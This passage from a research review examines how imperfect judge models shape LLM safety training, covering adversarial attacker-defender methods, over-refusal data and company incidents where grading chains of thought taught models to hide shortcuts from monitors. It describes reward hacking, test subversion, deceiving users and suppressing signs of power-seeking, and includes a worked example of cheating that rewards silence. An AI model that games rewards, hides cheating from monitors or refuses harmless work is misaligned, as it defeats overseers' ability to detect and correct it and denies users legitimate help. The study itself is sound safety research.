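The attacker won't help find these cases because it loses whatever the defender gains, so it earns nothing or loses points when the judge overlooks harm. Training should therefore steer the attacker away from the judge's wrong approvals and towards its wrong rejections, where the defender loses points for a good answer. This follows from the reward, but Liu and colleagues didn't test it. In an earlier version of the paper, half of the requests also reached the defender without rewriting, so the defender could still, by chance, reach cases where the judge overlooks harm.

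### Who graded the results

Three other papers from 2026 change parts of this design. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGame, which trains two separate models and has a judge compare pairs of responses. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoSafety, which leaves the chatbot unchanged and trains a small helper model to write a safety instruction at the start of each request. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) keeps one base model but gives each role its own small set of trainable parameters. MAGIC also separates the two roles and trains them in turns.

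If the judge that supplied the rewards also grades the finished safeguard, any mistake the safeguard learned from that judge will look like good behaviour.

| Method | Judge in training | Judge in the main safety tests | Tests with another judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-RedTeam** | WildGuard | WildGuard for several benchmarks | A HarmBench classifier and GPT-4o, on attacks that adapt to the defender |
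| **MAGIC** | Qwen3Guard | Qwen3Guard for the Qwen models | GPT-4o, on two sets of harmful requests |
| **AdvGame** | Qwen2.5-32B or Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4o | The main tests already use one |
| **EvoSafety** | Qwen3Guard | Qwen3Guard | GPT-4.1, for the attacker only |
| **Separate parameters for each role** | WildGuard | A public safety toolkit | GPT-5.4, on 100 harmful requests |

Liu and colleagues anticipated this problem and give reasons to think their gains are real. First, they trained a second defender with Qwen3Guard as the judge. WildGuard still graded it well, and it did better than the WildGuard-trained defender on 8 of 11 measures. This would be surprising if each defender had learned only the quirks of its own judge, although the two judges could make some of the same mistakes. Second, other judges found improvements too. With the HarmBench classifier as judge, the success rate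 of one kind of adaptive attack on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 30.5% before training to 18.5% after. With GPT-4o as judge, the success rate of another kind fell less, from 88% to 80%.

The third reason is that four of the benchmarks come with fixed labels. This is weaker evidence because those labels describe the requests, so the responses still have to be judged. Liu and colleagues' evaluation does this with a harmfulness or refusal classifier. It also cuts each answer off after 512 tokens, so harm that appears later doesn't count.

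Better evidence comes from two other groups, Wen and colleagues and Paulus and colleagues, who used different judges to test the public version of Qwen2.5-7B trained with Self-RedTeam. The table gives the share of adversarial harmful requests that got a harmful response before and after training.

| Benchmark | Liu and colleagues, mainly WildGuard | Wen and colleagues, Qwen3Guard | Paulus and colleagues, GPT-4o |
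|---|---|---|---|
| **HarmBench** | 27.8% → 16.1% | 36.3% → 23.7% | 31.6% → 16.8% |
| **WildGuardTest** | 30.3% → 17.9% | 36.5% → 25.5% | 38.6% → 22.0% |
| **WildJailbreak** | 86.4% → 48.9% | 70.1% → 44.2% | 69.6% → 41.1% |
| **DAN** | 39.0% → 22.2% | 32.7% → 32.3% | 36.3% → 36.3% |

On the first three benchmarks, the rate fell by between 30% and 47% whichever judge was used, so most of what the defender learned there was not specific to WildGuard. On DAN, a collection of prompts that users wrote to get around safeguards, the gain disappeared in both outside tests. La Malfa and colleagues found that the rate on DAN did fall, from 61.3% to 42.3%, so differences in how each team ran the test may matter as much as the judge. A mistake common to all the judges would not show up in any column.

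The results for MAGIC are less conclusive. Its training judge, Qwen3Guard, graded the main tests, and GPT-4o graded a separate test on the same 320 plainly worded harmful requests from HarmBench. The numbers of harmful responses from Qwen2.5-7B below are converted from percentages.

| Version of the model | Harmful according to Qwen3Guard | Harmful according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| **Untrained** | 80 | 82 |
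| **Self-RedTeam** | 15 | 62 |
| **MAGIC** | 6 | 43 |

MAGIC eliminated more than nine in ten of the harmful responses as judged by Qwen3Guard, but only about half as judged by GPT-4o. Wen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o distinguishes better between strong defenders because its scores are finer-grained. GPT-4o's counts include only responses that it gave its top score for harm, so a low threshold can't explain its higher counts of harmful responses.

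We would expect this pattern if the defender had learned to write harmful responses that Qwen3Guard approves, but it doesn't prove that. The defender trained with Self-RedTeam, whose usual judge is WildGuard, shows an even larger difference between the two counts. The two tests also used different software. On Qwen2.5-14B, they gave rates of 9.4% and 17.8% before any training, so the close match on the untrained 7B model may be partly luck. Wen and colleagues had both judges grade the same responses, but only for the untrained model. Repeating that comparison on the trained model, with people labelling the disputed responses, would show which judge was right.

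MAGIC also made the model safer by GPT-4o's standards. In another test, an untrained attacker rewrote 600 harmful requests, and GPT-4o judged that the attacks succeeded 37.3% of the time against the original model and 10.5% against the trained defender.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as a second judge to check whether their attacker had overfitted to Qwen3Guard. The attacker's average success rate was 92.8% when judged by Qwen3Guard and 86.3% when judged by GPT-4.1. The gap between the two judges was much larger for some attack methods that were not trained on Qwen3Guard's verdicts, at 34.5 percentage points in one case. This is some evidence against overfitting by the attacker, but the main results include no such check for the defender.

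The five studies show that safety training on a judge's verdicts can work well despite the judge's mistakes. However, none of them identified a particular mistake in its judge before training and then checked whether the safeguard had learned it.

### Pairwise verdicts and gibberish

AdvGame leaves fewer decisions to the judge. Each starting request is already labeled harmful or harmless in the training data, so the judge can't swap the rewards by misreading the doctor's question about sedatives. The judge still decides whether the attacker's rewriting kept the original meaning and which of two responses is better. The better response to a harmless request is the more helpful one, and the better response to a harmful request is the one that better redirects the user to safe, related information.

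Paulus and colleagues expected pairwise verdicts to be harder to exploit than scores for single responses, because a model that can't give consistent scores may still be able to tell which of two responses is better. To test this, they also trained a Qwen2.5-7B defender with a judge that scored each response separately.

| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard, with pairwise verdicts** | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
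| **Separate scores instead of pairwise verdicts** | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| **Pairwise verdicts, without averaging over recent versions** | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

The percentages are shares of harmful requests that GPT-4o judged successful. Paulus and colleagues take the worse results with separate scores as support for the idea that such scores are easier to exploit, but say that this may not hold universally. They don't identify any mistake that the defender exploited. A weaker or less stable training signal could also explain the effect of separate scores. In the standard version, the responses come from an average of the model's recent versions, which makes training more stable. Without this averaging (last row), the results were even worse, although the judge still compared pairs.

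Pairwise verdicts also have known weaknesses. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found the strong preference for apologies in pairwise comparisons. And if replies to harmful requests are supposed to offer safe information on a related subject, they will often combine a refusal with other content, and several audited judges made mistakes on such mixed replies.

AdvGame also differs from Self-RedTeam in how it rewards the attacker. Paulus and colleagues argue that an attacker whose reward is simply the opposite of the defender's can win too easily, by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. The defender would then practise handling confusing text when it needs to practise recognising harmful requests. The judge is right to give gibberish a low score, so the fault lies in rewarding the attacker for it.

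In AdvGame, the attacker wins only if the defender helps with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. La Malfa and colleagues, who kept the attacker's and defender's rewards opposite, sometimes saw their models collapse into strings of exclamation marks. They attribute this to unstable training of the small parameter sets, so it isn't clear that the attacker caused the collapse.

### Safeguards that refuse too much

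La Malfa and colleagues also criticise the theorem behind Self-RedTeam because a defender that refuses everything can be part of a Nash equilibrium, as can an ideal defender that helps with every harmless request. The theorem assumes that a refusal always earns 0. If the attacker sends only requests on which no answer can earn more than 0, the defender gains nothing by answering, and the attacker can't push a refusing defender below 0, so neither side has a reason to change. Reaching an equilibrium therefore guarantees a kind of safety but not usefulness.

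In actual training, the defender loses points for refusing a harmless request, and the finished models did not refuse everything. La Malfa and colleagues tested Qwen models on XSTest, a benchmark for needless refusals, and found that Self-RedTeam lowered the models' answer rate on harmless questions by only 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points.

Some models did become much too strict on one kind of request. XSTest contains short questions with alarming words, while the harmless part of WildJailbreak contains longer requests written in the style of an attack. The table gives the share of each that the models answered.

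| Model | XSTest | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B, untrained** | 94.0% | 99.2% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B, trained on plain requests without an attacker** | 99.6% | 49.6% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B, MAGIC** | 94.5% | 96.8% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B, untrained** | 84.4% | 98.8% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B, Self-RedTeam** | 75.6% | 72.8% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B, AdvGame** | 88.0% | 69.9% |

The Qwen figures come from Wen and colleagues and the Llama figures from Paulus and colleagues, who trained their own copy of the Self-RedTeam model. In Liu and colleagues' own tests, their copy answered 93.6% of the WildJailbreak requests. A developer who tested only on XSTest would have concluded that the second and last models had become more helpful.

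Wrong verdicts could have caused some of these refusals, if the judge mislabelled harmless requests because they resembled attacks. One simpler explanation is that the second model learned to associate the style with harm because its training included no rewritten requests. None of the studies reports how often its judge mislabelled harmless requests of this kind during training.

Under MAGIC's reward, a single strict verdict could train a chatbot to refuse needlessly. Qwen3Guard labels a response safe, unsafe or controversial, and Wen and colleagues treat controversial responses as harmful. If the training data correctly marks the doctor's question as harmless but Qwen3Guard calls a careful answer controversial, the answer loses 1 for apparent harm and gains 0.5 for not refusing, a total of −0.5. A refusal gains 1 for being harmless and loses 0.5 for being needless, a total of +0.5. The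 chatbot would learn to refuse, even though the reward penalizes needless refusals. With a correct verdict, the answer would earn 1.5, more than the refusal's 0.5. Wen and colleagues use the same guard model for both parts of the reward, so nothing in the reward would correct the mistake.

Raising the penalty for a needless refusal above 1 would make answering score higher than refusing in this case, but it would also make the chatbot more likely to give harmful answers when the judge has wrongly labelled the request harmless. EvoSafety is more lenient here and gives a controversial response half marks.

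Zhang and colleagues describe two kinds of reward hacking that they had to prevent in EvoSafety. When they rewarded the attacker only for harmful responses, it drifted from the original requests and collected rewards for other harmful content. They now reward it only if its rewriting also stays similar enough to the request. When they trained the helper model only on harmful requests, it could earn the full reward by writing the same refusal instruction every time, so they mixed in harmless requests, which the chatbot had to answer correctly.

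In both cases the judge could have been right every time. The responses really were harmful in the first case and safe in the second, but the reward left out something the developers wanted.

The harmless requests that fixed the second problem were school mathematics questions. These have an answer key, so the judge's mistakes can't affect the reward on them. But mathematics questions rarely mention anything dangerous, so the helper model can do well by blocking every alarming request and allowing the mathematics questions. This training leaves out harmless requests that mention something dangerous, such as the doctor's question.

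### Classifiers trained on labels from other models

The judge's mistakes can enter a separate classifier's training data before training starts, when developers create, correct or filter the labels. The developers of Protect, a guard model for companies' AI systems, used a teacher model that changed about 21% of the labels in their data. Changing so many labels improves the data only if many of the original labels were wrong. Suppose the labels are yes-or-no and 15% were wrong at first. Even if the teacher corrected all of those, its remaining changes, 6% of all labels, must have made correct labels wrong. Every change could have been a correction only if at least 21% of the original labels were wrong.

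The number of label changes also doesn't show which topics they affect, and wrong changes do far more damage if they reverse most of the labels on one topic, such as sedation.

Filtering can be harmful even when every original label is right. One 2025 pipeline drops examples labelled unsafe if its judges don't recognise them as unsafe. This removes harmless texts that were mislabelled, but it also removes harmful texts when the judges miss the harm.

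Suppose a data set contains 1,000 harmful texts, all correctly labelled. Of these, 900 are of common kinds, and the judges recognise 95% of them. The other 100 recommend drug doses that are dangerous for a particular patient, and the judges recognise only 20% of them. The data set also contains 100 harmless texts about doses, which the filter keeps.

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
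| **Harmful texts of common kinds** | 900 | 855 |
| **Harmful texts about doses** | 100 | 20 |
| **Harmless texts about doses** | 100 | 100 |
| **Share of dose texts marked unsafe** | 50% | 17% |

Before filtering, the classifier had equal numbers of texts about dangerous and safe doses to learn from. Afterwards, five out of six of these texts are marked safe. A classifier that can't tell the two groups apart will learn to let all of them through, including the dangerous ones the judges missed. A strong pretrained model might still learn the distinction from the 20 remaining dangerous examples, but those were easy for the judges and may not resemble the rest.

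Leaving good examples out of the training data often does little damage, as in rejection sampling, but this filter removes 80% of the harmful texts on one topic. It would be worse if the judges relabeled the missed texts as safe, because only 20 of the 200 dose texts would then be labeled unsafe.

A developer might not notice the problem, because the filter removes only 12.5% of the harmful texts and the developer may assume that most of those were labelling errors. If the same filter also prepared the test set, the test would contain very few of the dangerous doses that the classifier now misses, so the score would probably go up.

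DT-Guard, another guard model, relies on votes among models and on checks by experts. Voting works well when the models make different mistakes. If three models are each independently wrong on 20% of texts, the majority is wrong on 10.4%. But if all three overlook dangerous doses for patients with kidney disease, they vote unanimously for the wrong label, which then looks like one of the most reliable in the data.

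Whether experts can catch such a mistake depends on which texts they see. Experts who review only split votes will never see a unanimous mistake. Experts who review a random sample might see it, but this kind of check is much better at finding common mistakes than rare ones. If the topic makes up 0.5% of the data, a sample of 200 texts has a 37% chance of containing no example. An expert who does see the text also has to know enough medicine to spot the problem.

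Classifiers trained on model-made labels can then serve as judges. Qwen models voted on labels for Qwen3Guard, which then supplied the rewards for MAGIC and EvoSafety. In several of the MAGIC runs, the defender was also a Qwen model. A blind spot shared by Qwen models could pass through every step without any disagreement. Neither Wen and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues traced a wrong label along this chain, so how often this happens is unknown.

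EvoSafety's helper model can also work as a classifier that blocks requests. In this role it blocked 99.6% of the attacks in a test, compared with 85.5% for Qwen3Guard, whose verdicts it was trained on. The helper could well outperform Qwen3Guard here, because those verdicts were on the chatbot's responses, whereas in this test Qwen3Guard had to judge the request alone. But the test contained only attacks that had succeeded against an unprotected chatbot, and Qwen3Guard was the evaluation judge that decided what counted as a success. Any attack whose harmful response Qwen3Guard missed was therefore left out of the test. The harmless requests came from general mathematics and knowledge benchmarks, so the near-perfect score on them is little evidence of how the helper would treat the doctor.

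## Grading mistakes in companies' training runs

None of the studies of safeguards traced a known mistake from the judge into the trained model. AI companies have sometimes worked backwards from odd behaviour or a fault in their training software, looking for its connection to the rewards. In some cases the judge scored responses too high. In others the judge scored correctly, but the company had accidentally let it see text that training was not supposed to influence.

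### A reward that favoured goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how staff then checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins and asked colleagues to include those words in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which OpenAI didn't find especially alarming at the time.

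Mentions of the creatures became more common again with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found them concentrated in responses from ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose and whose instructions asked for playful language. Responses with this personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so mentions were about 78 times as common per response as elsewhere.

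OpenAI had trained the Nerdy personality with a separate reward. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs on the same task that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with either word higher.

It's debatable whether any single verdict was wrong, since OpenAI wanted playful metaphors and one mention of a goblin does no harm. The mistake was a consistent preference for one kind of playfulness. A goblin, like the word "Certainly" in the arithmetic experiments, fits into almost any answer without making it less correct.

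The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but it found that creature words increased during training by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. For example, if the share of Nerdy responses mentioning goblins rose from 1% to 3%, the share of other responses mentioning them might rise from 0.01% to 0.03%, which would be easy to miss.

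OpenAI thinks that reusing model outputs as training data helped the habit grow. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become tics too, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI doesn't say how many of these examples came from model outputs, and it reports no comparison with a model trained without them.

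OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction in Codex against mentioning them.

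The mistake therefore grew from one model to the next, at least until OpenAI intervened. This is good evidence that training pushes models toward what a judge overrates, but weaker evidence that reusing outputs entrenches a mistake, because GPT-5.5 may have trained on the faulty reward as well as on the old outputs.

The effects of a safety reward could spread in the same way, though this is an inference from a case about style. Suppose a developer rewards extra caution only on teenagers' accounts, and the judge slightly overrates replies that tell the user to see a doctor. The chatbot might start giving doctors the same advice. That would be harder to notice than goblins, because people expect a chatbot to be cautious. Users and employees alerted OpenAI to the goblins when no test score had fallen.

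### Why developers want reasoning left ungraded

The other cases concern the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, known as its chain of thought. Companies use this text as a safeguard by having a second model, the monitor, read it along with the model's actions. The monitor can stop an agent before it causes harm. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this as typical practice. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), monitoring models' reasoning revealed that some subverted tests in coding tasks, deceived users or gave up on hard problems.

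A monitor can catch a bad plan in a model's reasoning only if the model writes it down. A model that loses reward for incriminating reasoning can behave better, or it can stop mentioning what it does. OpenAI found that penalising "bad thoughts" didn't stop most of the misbehaviour and taught models to hide their intent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), calls this kind of monitoring a "fragile opportunity". According to the technology news site TNW (2026), they asked developers to measure how well monitors can follow their models, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or deploy a model.

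The monitor also depends on the model being unable to edit its reasoning at will. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treats this inability as reassuring. But the degree of control varies between companies' models. Cheng (2026), in a series of forum comments titled *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a benchmark of this control than any current model.

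A made-up example shows how a judge with sound verdicts can teach a model to hide its cheating. When the model attempts a coding task honestly, it succeeds half the time and earns a reward of 1 for each success. It can also cheat with a program that recognises the tests, which earns 1 unless the judge notices. The judge notices 90% of cheating if it can read the model's reasoning and the model admits the cheating there, and 40% otherwise.

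| | Average reward if the judge sees the reasoning | Average reward if the judge sees only the program |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest attempt** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Cheating, with an admission** | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| **Cheating, without an admission** | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Showing the judge the model's reasoning gives the highest reward to cheating that the reasoning doesn't mention, so training makes such cheating more common. If the judge sees only the program, cheating is still rewarded, but the model gains nothing by leaving it out of its reasoning. A monitor can then read about the cheating there, and the developer can fix the tests.

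The judge's accuracy before training would mislead a developer here. If the model admits all its cheating at first, a judge that reads the reasoning approves only 10% of the cheating, while a judge that sees only the program approves 60%, so a developer choosing the setup with the higher *J* would show the judge the reasoning. Once the model stopped admitting anything, that judge would approve 60% too, and the monitor would no longer have the admissions as evidence.

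### A penalty on written reasoning at Google

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a similar effect at Google, which had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. Cheng quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The training run was small and "not part of any production model", so it shows only what such a penalty can do.

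During the run, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% fall was in the vocabulary, not in how often the model cheated or admitted to cheating. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a period at the start, and the 26% rise means that it took 126 in a similar period at the end. Silent shortcuts then rose from about 11 to 46, while admitted ones fell only from 89 to 80. The vocabulary fell much further, perhaps because the model mentioned its shortcuts more briefly or stopped discussing ones it decided against.

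Google compared this with a similar run in which it had hidden the reasoning. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the model's silence about cheating. The quoted comparison covers only what the model wrote, so it doesn't show whether the penalty also caused the rise in cheating.

A judge is right to penalise a shortcut that the policy admits to. But the penalty falls on the admission as well as the shortcut, so the policy can avoid it by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. If the judge then misses the shortcut, it wrongly approves the work, and the policy can exploit that mistake. Of the company cases about reasoning, this one most clearly supports the view that training pushes a policy towards its judge's mistakes. Dragan and Popa cite it as a reason Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

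### Exposed reasoning in Claude's training

Anthropic made this kind of error while training models it later released. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, and a colleague collect the incidents from the company's own system cards and risk reports in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026).

With Claude Opus 4, the cause seems to have been that staff had not decided whether to keep the reasoning away from the training signal. A technical error later exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic noticed that error, but a separate one went undetected for a long time. It exposed the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

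Anthropic said the larger error affected only operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. One reader of the post argued that the reward on such tasks depends only on whether the model did the job, so its reasoning couldn't have affected the reward. Others replied that developers often include general rules of conduct in a judge's instructions, and that even a judge grading only task completion might mark down a model that announced a plan to cheat.

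Among later models, the error affected 7.8% of episodes for Opus 4.7 and far fewer for Opus 4.8. According to a commenter who cites the system card, this reduction did not significantly change how often the model acted stealthily in SHADE-Arena, a test in which models pursue hidden tasks while a monitor watches, or the results of tests of how well a monitor can follow the model's reasoning. This is evidence against a large effect, but the two models probably differ in other ways. Greenblatt and the colleague also warn that if a company uses an affected model to start off the reasoning of its successors, those successors could inherit part of the damage.

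These incidents don't clearly support any of the three views, because the disclosures don't show that the reasoning changed the rewards. The incidents do show how long a fault can go unnoticed when nobody checks what the judge receives. Greenblatt suggests reading 100 random examples of the judge's exact input. With 8% of episodes affected, this check would find at least one exposed chain of thought 99.98% of the time. It would have caught the smaller error in Opus 4.6 at most 1% of the time.

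The post also suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in a transcript and checks whether the reward changes. Even if a judge's scores vary from run to run, the test should reveal any difference larger than the usual variation.

### OpenAI's search for harm and Redwood's reply

Greenblatt's post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its judges had seen the reasoning too. It had built a system to detect this automatically and had run it on past training. In GPT-5.4 Thinking's training, the affected judge had graded 1.5% of the responses. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses the disclosure. OpenAI had shared a draft with Redwood and expanded it in response to Redwood's questions.

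OpenAI concluded that the fault was unlikely to have had substantial effects. According to Redwood, it had three kinds of evidence.

1. It compared the judge's scores with and without access to the reasoning. The two versions agreed about as often as two judges without access whose instructions differed slightly.
2. A measure of how well a monitor can follow the model stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on this measure, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
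3. In separate experiments, OpenAI put pressure on models' reasoning and found that various properties of the text didn't change. All but one of these experiments applied the pressure to more samples than the accident had affected in any released model.

Redwood mostly agreed. It estimated that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern that the accident had raised about deploying the models.

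Redwood is still concerned about an effect too small for these tests to detect. Two judges with slightly different instructions might disagree 3% of the time, so OpenAI's comparison can't rule out that seeing the reasoning changed 1% of verdicts. Redwood imagines a model that mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected responses, and a judge that marks it down only when it does. The model could learn to omit these remarks without changing the rest of its reasoning or its monitorability score.

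In that scenario, the judge would penalise 0.1% of 1.5% of responses, or 15 in a million. The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake. Redwood guesses that the whole run might have used ten trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The penalised responses would then contain about 150 million tokens. Redwood argues that even a tiny fraction of such a run could exceed the training in almost all research on how quickly reinforcement learning makes reasoning less readable. This argument is weaker with the corrected figure, but it still applies.

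The argument also holds only if the judge's reaction is systematic, since random differences in scores would mostly cancel. OpenAI's separate experiments provide some evidence against the scenario, but they tested other properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, and training may change different properties at different speeds. Redwood estimates about a 3% chance that the accident suppressed signs of power-seeking or something similarly worrying. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they considered its scenario unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

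Even then, the monitor might work during use, because a model that attempted something damaging would probably have to plan it in its reasoning. The company would mainly lose early evidence that the model had bad goals.

Redwood also warns against focusing too much on these accidents, because reasoning can become less informative even when none occur. OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes models on the outputs of earlier ones, which could pass on their habits of reasoning. Rewards for the final answer can also change the reasoning that precedes it. Greenblatt suspects this has already happened to Claude, which sometimes does its thinking in the answer, the part the judge is supposed to see. On this view, Claude's reasoning reveals less than that of OpenAI's models, and the accidents are not the main cause.

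## Which remedies work on which mistakes

OpenAI could remove the reward that favoured goblins because people had noticed the goblins. Many of a judge's mistakes are harder to notice, so developers also need remedies for mistakes they haven't found. Researchers disagree about whether a training loop can recover using only the judge and the models inside it or needs an outside check, such as human labels. The answer depends on the kind of mistake, and Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested almost every remedy against only one kind.

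| Remedy | Mistakes it suits | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| **Correcting the reward** | Random ones | The judge's error rates |
| **Shuffling** | Those caused by something irrelevant that the developer controls | Nothing beyond the judge |
| **A panel of judges** | Those peculiar to one judge | Judges that err on different cases |
| **A critic** | Wrong approvals that an argument can expose | A judge that can follow the argument |
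| **True labels** | Any, if the labels cover the right cases | An outside source of truth |
| **Mechanical checks** | Faults that a fixed rule can detect | A rule that matches the goal |

### Correcting the reward for known error rates

If a judge's mistakes are random and the developer knows how common they are, a simple formula removes their effect on the average reward:

$$\hat r = \frac{v - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

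Here *v* is the verdict, 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. A good response gets an average verdict of TPR, so its average corrected reward is (TPR − FPR)/*J*, which is 1. A bad response gets an average verdict of FPR, so its average corrected reward is 0. A perfect judge would give the same averages.

The correction makes individual rewards noisier. The verdict on a good response has variance TPR(1 − TPR), and dividing the verdict by *J* divides that variance by *J*².

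| Good and bad responses approved | *J* | Reward for approval | Reward for rejection | Variance for a good response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **90% and 30%** | 0.60 | 1.17 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| **70% and 50%** | 0.20 | 2.50 | −2.50 | 5.25 |
| **60% and 55%** | 0.05 | 9.00 | −11.00 | 96 |

In the last row the averages are still exactly right, but estimating them as precisely as in the first row would take nearly 400 times as many verdicts.

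Ordinary GRPO cancels the correction, because subtracting the group's mean removes the shift by FPR and dividing by the standard deviation removes the division by *J*. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either drop the division by the standard deviation or divide by an estimate of the spread of a perfect judge's rewards. If they drop it and use one pair of error rates for all questions, the correction just multiplies every advantage by 1/*J*, which is equivalent to raising the learning rate and weakening the penalty for drift in proportion. This fits their theory, in which random mistakes lower the final result by weakening the reward relative to that penalty.

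To estimate the error rates, the researchers set aside 20% of the training data and altered half of the correct answers to make wrong ones. On school mathematics, the version without the division raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 percentage points, depending on the models. On programming, where the reward model approved 53% of bad programs, the gains were 0.1 and 1.5 points.

Some of these gains may be chance. The plain correction should cancel out in ordinary GRPO and leave accuracy unchanged, yet accuracy with it was 3.7 points lower for one reward model and 0.8 points higher for the other. The drop more likely reflects variation between runs, though El Mansouri and colleagues take it as confirmation that the correction also needs the adjusted spread.

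The estimated rates may also be too low. A correct answer with one number changed is probably easier to reject than a plausible mistake from the policy itself. The rates can also change during training, as they did for Zhou's judge.

Cai, Wang and Liu (2025) derive two corrections in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*. Their "backward" correction makes the average reward unbiased, as the formula above does. Their "forward" correction needs only the rate of wrong rejections, and it stays stable under heavier noise because it doesn't divide by *J*, which is small when the noise is heavy. One rate can be enough because subtracting TPR from every verdict gives good responses an average of 0 and bad ones an average of −*J*, so the average update points in the right direction even though its size is wrong. To estimate the rate during training, Cai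 and colleagues have a small language model recheck some of the responses that a rule-based checker rejected.

According to Gupta and Joshi, the forward correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker wrongly rejected certain answer formats. When the mistakes came from real checkers, the two corrections raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* tested the forward correction on wrong answer keys that came from the model's own errors. The correction failed even with the true error rate, probably because one overall rate can't describe mistakes that concentrate on particular questions. *J* is negative on the questions with wrong keys, so a correction based on a positive overall *J* still favors wrong answers over correct ones there. If the mistakes concentrate on one topic, such as sedation, a separate correction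 for that topic could work, but measuring *J* there requires true labels.

Another possible remedy for random mistakes is to sample more responses. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this on two small Qwen2.5 models by flipping verdicts on school mathematics problems and varying the number of responses per problem. The accuracy gap persisted even with many more responses. More responses make the average push more precise but don't restore the strength it loses when *J* is low.

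### Making a systematic mistake random

Developers can sometimes turn a systematic mistake into a random one, which does much less harm in training. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents to use tools safely and refuse harmful tasks. The agent made four attempts at each task, and a judge compared every pair to decide which was safer and more appropriate. In one training run, the judge preferred the attempt it saw first in about 60% of comparisons. Because the software had put each pair in random order, this preference only added noise and didn't favour any attempt on average.

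Suppose a judge picks the safer of two similar replies 65% of the time when it comes first and 45% of the time when it comes second. Suppose also that the developer always puts the new chatbot's reply second, and that this reply is usually the safer one. The judge will be wrong on 55% of the pairs where the new reply is safer, and training will make the chatbot less safe. If the developer randomizes the order, the judge is right 55% of the time whichever chatbot wrote the safer reply, so training slowly makes the chatbot safer.

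Shuffling probably mattered less for Agarwal and colleagues than it would in this example, because all four attempts came from the same agent and their original order carried little information. Shuffling also leaves noise behind, which may partly explain why the agent's harm score ranged from 0.03 to 0.15, on a scale of 0 to 1, across six runs with identical settings. A developer can remove the position effect from each comparison by asking the judge for a verdict in both orders and counting contradictory verdicts as a tie, but this doubles the number of calls.

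The same approach should work for other irrelevant features that the developer controls. For example, switching at random between several wordings of the rules would keep one wording's mistakes from recurring throughout training.

Shuffling can't remove mistakes that depend on the response itself, such as approving any response that opens with an apology. A developer could have another model rephrase each response before it reaches the judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which 43% of a policy's gain in reward disappeared after rephrasing, which suggests that much of the gain came from style. But rephrasing can lose details that matter, such as a dose.

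### Why nine judges can count as two

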